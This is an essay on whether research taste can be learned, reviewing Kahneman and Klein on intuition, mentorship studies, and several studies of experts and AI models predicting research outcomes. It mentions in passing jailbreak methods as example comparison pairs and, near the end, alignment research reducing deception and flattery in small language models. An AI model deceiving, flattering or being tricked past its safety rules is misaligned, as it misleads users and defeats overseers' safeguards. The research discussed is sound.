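The psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his career studying firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgements were often very good, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his showing how often intuition fails. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) report that they expected to disagree but found that they agreed about most things. They adopted Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation reminds the expert of something, and that memory supplies the answer. This fits Nanda's view that people mostly learn taste from examples. Kahneman and Klein also think, as he does, that talent matters.

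They set two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit can learn to spot infected babies before blood tests come back positive, because infection has early signs and the nurse sees many babies. A trader can't learn to pick shares this way, because the price already reflects any public sign that a share will do well. Long-term political forecasting seems just as hopeless. In a study by Philip Tetlock that lasted about fifteen years, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

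Tactical taste meets both conditions fairly well. Someone who trains probes on language models all week sees similar situations repeatedly, and often learns the same day whether a hunch was right.

Strategic taste is more doubtful. A researcher takes on few big projects, the results can be hard to interpret, and the field's models and methods may change before the results come in. Choosing problems could still be more like playing poker than like picking shares. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a regular environment because a skilled player makes better bets, even though many of them lose. But a poker player can play thousands of hands, while a researcher who starts one big project a year will start about forty in a career.

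They also found that expertise is usually patchy. Auditors who are good with hard data such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. This counts against Nanda's view that good research judgement is a fairly general skill. Someone who designs excellent experiments may still be poor at choosing problems and not realise it, because people can't reliably tell which of their intuitions come from skill. Nanda's excitement about an odd plot is therefore more reliable than his excitement about a new research direction, even if the two feel the same.

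Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was infecting them. Something similar could happen in research if a famous scientist calls a direction promising, dozens of researchers start working on it, and people take the many resulting papers as proof that the scientist was right.

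The nurses couldn't at first explain how they knew a baby was ill. Researchers then questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. A later project turned these signs into a training programme for new nurses. So Nanda is probably right that newcomers should ask for a mentor's reasons, but they may learn more by going through one past decision in detail than by asking how to choose a problem.

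### Do good mentors pass something on?

A mentor's contribution is hard to measure because talented students tend to choose successful mentors. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to separate the mentor's contribution from the student's talent using records of 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They grouped mentors who were similar on 11 measures, such as field, citations and number of students. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Since nobody could have predicted this from the records, the students of all the mentors in a group should have been about equally talented.

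After adjusting for other factors, Ma and colleagues estimated that students of the future prizewinners were about twice as likely to win prizes themselves. Both groups of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities. For about ten years the future prizewinners' students had the weaker records, averaging 28 citations a year against the other group's 37, but they later overtook that group. Good judgement about problems might show up late like this, because important work can take years to gain recognition.

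One possible explanation is that these mentors passed on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to write down and that people pick up by working together. Ma and colleagues give choosing problems as one example. But they didn't measure tacit knowledge, and the students may have differed in ways the records don't show. Prizewinners may also be better placed to nominate their former students for prizes.

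Students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors and co-wrote only a small share of their papers with them. This suggests a mentor's choice of topic isn't the most useful thing to copy. Someone who has only learned to predict a mentor's opinions about the mentor's speciality may have missed the more valuable part of what the mentor could teach.

The finding doesn't prove that independence causes success, though. Very able students may be more likely to go their own way. The share of papers written with a mentor also falls as a career gets longer. A scientist who wrote five papers with a mentor and 95 without has a share of 5 per cent, while one who left research after the first five has 100 per cent. The study adjusts for citations and number of co-authors, but this may remove only part of the effect.

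Students whose mentors had many students also did somewhat worse. That is a reason to ask how much time a mentor will have, as well as how good they are.

### Can experts pick the better idea?

Imitating a mentor's judgement only helps if the judgement is good. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well experts could predict research results. They collected pairs of methods that AI papers had compared, such as two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. They then asked 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, which method in each pair had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks, or standard tests. The researchers were divided by topic into groups of five. They read descriptions of both methods and spent about nine minutes on each pair.

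The experts did no better than chance. The majority vote of five researchers was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9 per cent. Taking only the best researcher on each topic raised the score to 60 per cent, but Wen and colleagues picked them after seeing everyone's results. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing at random would get just over six right on average, which is more than 60 per cent. So the 60 per cent score isn't evidence that some of the researchers had unusually good taste.

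The experts also agreed less than it seems. Each matched the majority 75.1 per cent of the time, but that majority included their own vote. If five people flipped coins instead, each would match the majority 69 per cent of the time on average, because they would split 5–0 in one case out of 16, 4–1 in five and 3–2 in ten.

These results seem to count against Nanda's advice to learn from a mentor's verdicts, but not enough to dismiss it. With 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, and Wen and colleagues chose a difficult set. A mentor usually knows more about a student's project than anyone can learn from two summaries in nine minutes, and can ask questions. The experts also compared methods for a fixed goal. Nobody asked them which problem was worth working on or which experiment would be most informative, and these decisions make up much of what Nanda means by taste.

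The study also found that the experts often picked the more mathematically complex method in pairs chosen because that method had lost. Newcomers could learn to avoid this mistake.

### What a machine learned from 6,000 examples

Wen and colleagues then trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the same task. It started out at about chance. After fine-tuning on 6,000 pairs with the answers attached, it was right on 77 per cent of 1,585 test pairs. Each test pair included at least one idea published after the model's original training data ended, so the result couldn't simply have come from that data. Of the 45 pairs the experts judged, the trained system got 29 right (64.4 per cent), compared with the experts' 22.

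This is the best evidence that at least one kind of research judgement can be learned from examples. The task must contain some regularities, or the training wouldn't have helped with new ideas. That meets the first of the two conditions for trusting intuition, at least for choosing between methods.

But a person would struggle to get as many examples. Someone who finished four projects a year would need 1,500 years to see 6,000 results. Even with 240 answers a year from a mentor, they would need 25 years. Kahneman and Klein noted that statistical methods tend to beat people when the cues are weak, because the methods detect faint patterns and apply them consistently. The patterns GPT-4.1 learned may be this faint, in which case people wouldn't necessarily learn to notice them, even with practice.

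People may learn more from each example if they already know the field. The older GPT-3.5-turbo improved only from 45 to 53.7 per cent after training on the same pairs. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because of its stronger reasoning and greater knowledge of recent research. If prior knowledge helps people in the same way, that supports Nanda's advice to learn the field's basic concepts early.

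Nanda also thinks newcomers should learn the reasons behind a verdict, but the results on this are mixed. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, using its own explanations as examples, its accuracy stayed near chance. They kept only explanations that led to the right answer, but a model that is mostly guessing can reach a right answer for a bad reason. A beginner who explains their own results to themselves could have the same problem.

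Reasons from a better source seem to work. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained much smaller models, with 8 billion weights, on a similar task. They started from explanations written by GPT-5 or taken from published papers, then let the model practise and rewarded it for right answers. It reached 71.35 per cent, against 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 itself. Yet a model trained on the answers alone did better still, at 77.1 per cent. For these models, reasons made the judgements easier to check but didn't make them more accurate. (The untrained model was far below half, although the paper gives its score as both 30 and about 20 per cent.)

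The task was easier than real forecasting in two ways. Mule and colleagues drew the training and main test ideas from the same years, so the main test didn't require the model to predict the future. Even the pairs they classed as hard had scores about one standard deviation apart, but researchers often have to choose between ideas that would turn out about equally well.

### Do experts agree about what is worth doing?

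When researchers choose which AI safety project to spend the next four months on, there are usually no results to check the answer against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experts' preferences as the answers, to find out whether AI models could judge proposals as experienced safety researchers do.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 project proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a comparison between two proposals only if a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

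They estimated that other researchers, who hadn't taken part in the discussion, would agree with these preferences 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. Fable 5 reached 60 per cent only at its highest reasoning setting, and scored 48 per cent at low effort.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the researchers in *TASTE* could talk to each other and change their minds, while the models couldn't. One of the paper's authors accepted that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

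The 77 per cent figure also overstates how much experts agree in general. Overall, researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time before the discussions and 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement rose clearly only among strongly confident judgements, from 59 to 68 per cent, and these made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. Choosing pairs with a large gap in scores raised it further. So a newcomer who asks two mentors about the same ordinary proposal may well get opposite answers. It would help to ask how sure each mentor is.

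Baig and colleagues also analysed why the researchers disagreed. In 23 per cent of cases, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21 per cent, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of progress differently. In 17 per cent, one of them had misread the proposal. Experiments could in principle settle the first kind of disagreement, but not the second, which is partly about what people value. Someone who learns to predict a mentor's verdicts may pick up the mentor's values along with their knowledge, without telling the two apart.

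The main limitation is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with ten researchers, and a model with a perfect score would reproduce their mistakes. The researchers came from MATS and Constellation, a research centre for AI safety, so they may share assumptions that other experts would reject.

### What AI agents change for a newcomer

AI agents can now run small experiments on their own, which lets newcomers test more of their ideas. In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) had six models read seven recent NLP papers, propose experiments, predict the results and rank their proposals. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, with a limit of 45 minutes each on one graphics processor. AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. But the experiments the models ranked highest weren't clearly better than the ones they had written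 down first, so a newcomer shouldn't rely on an agent to choose. Newcomers could instead train their own judgement by ranking five ideas, having an agent test them all and comparing the results with their ranking. They would see how their rejected ideas turn out, which they rarely learn from papers or their own projects. They would still have to check the work, because many experiments from the smaller models ran properly without answering the question.

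When success is easy to measure, agents can already come up with better ideas than experienced people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods to reduce ten measurable faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Newcomers will probably find it harder to stand out by improving a score on an existing benchmark, and may do better to learn which questions are worth asking when no benchmark exists. AI companies still seem to leave the choice of research questions to people. Kanke cites a 2026 assessment by the AI evaluator METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading companies relied on agents to set their research agendas.
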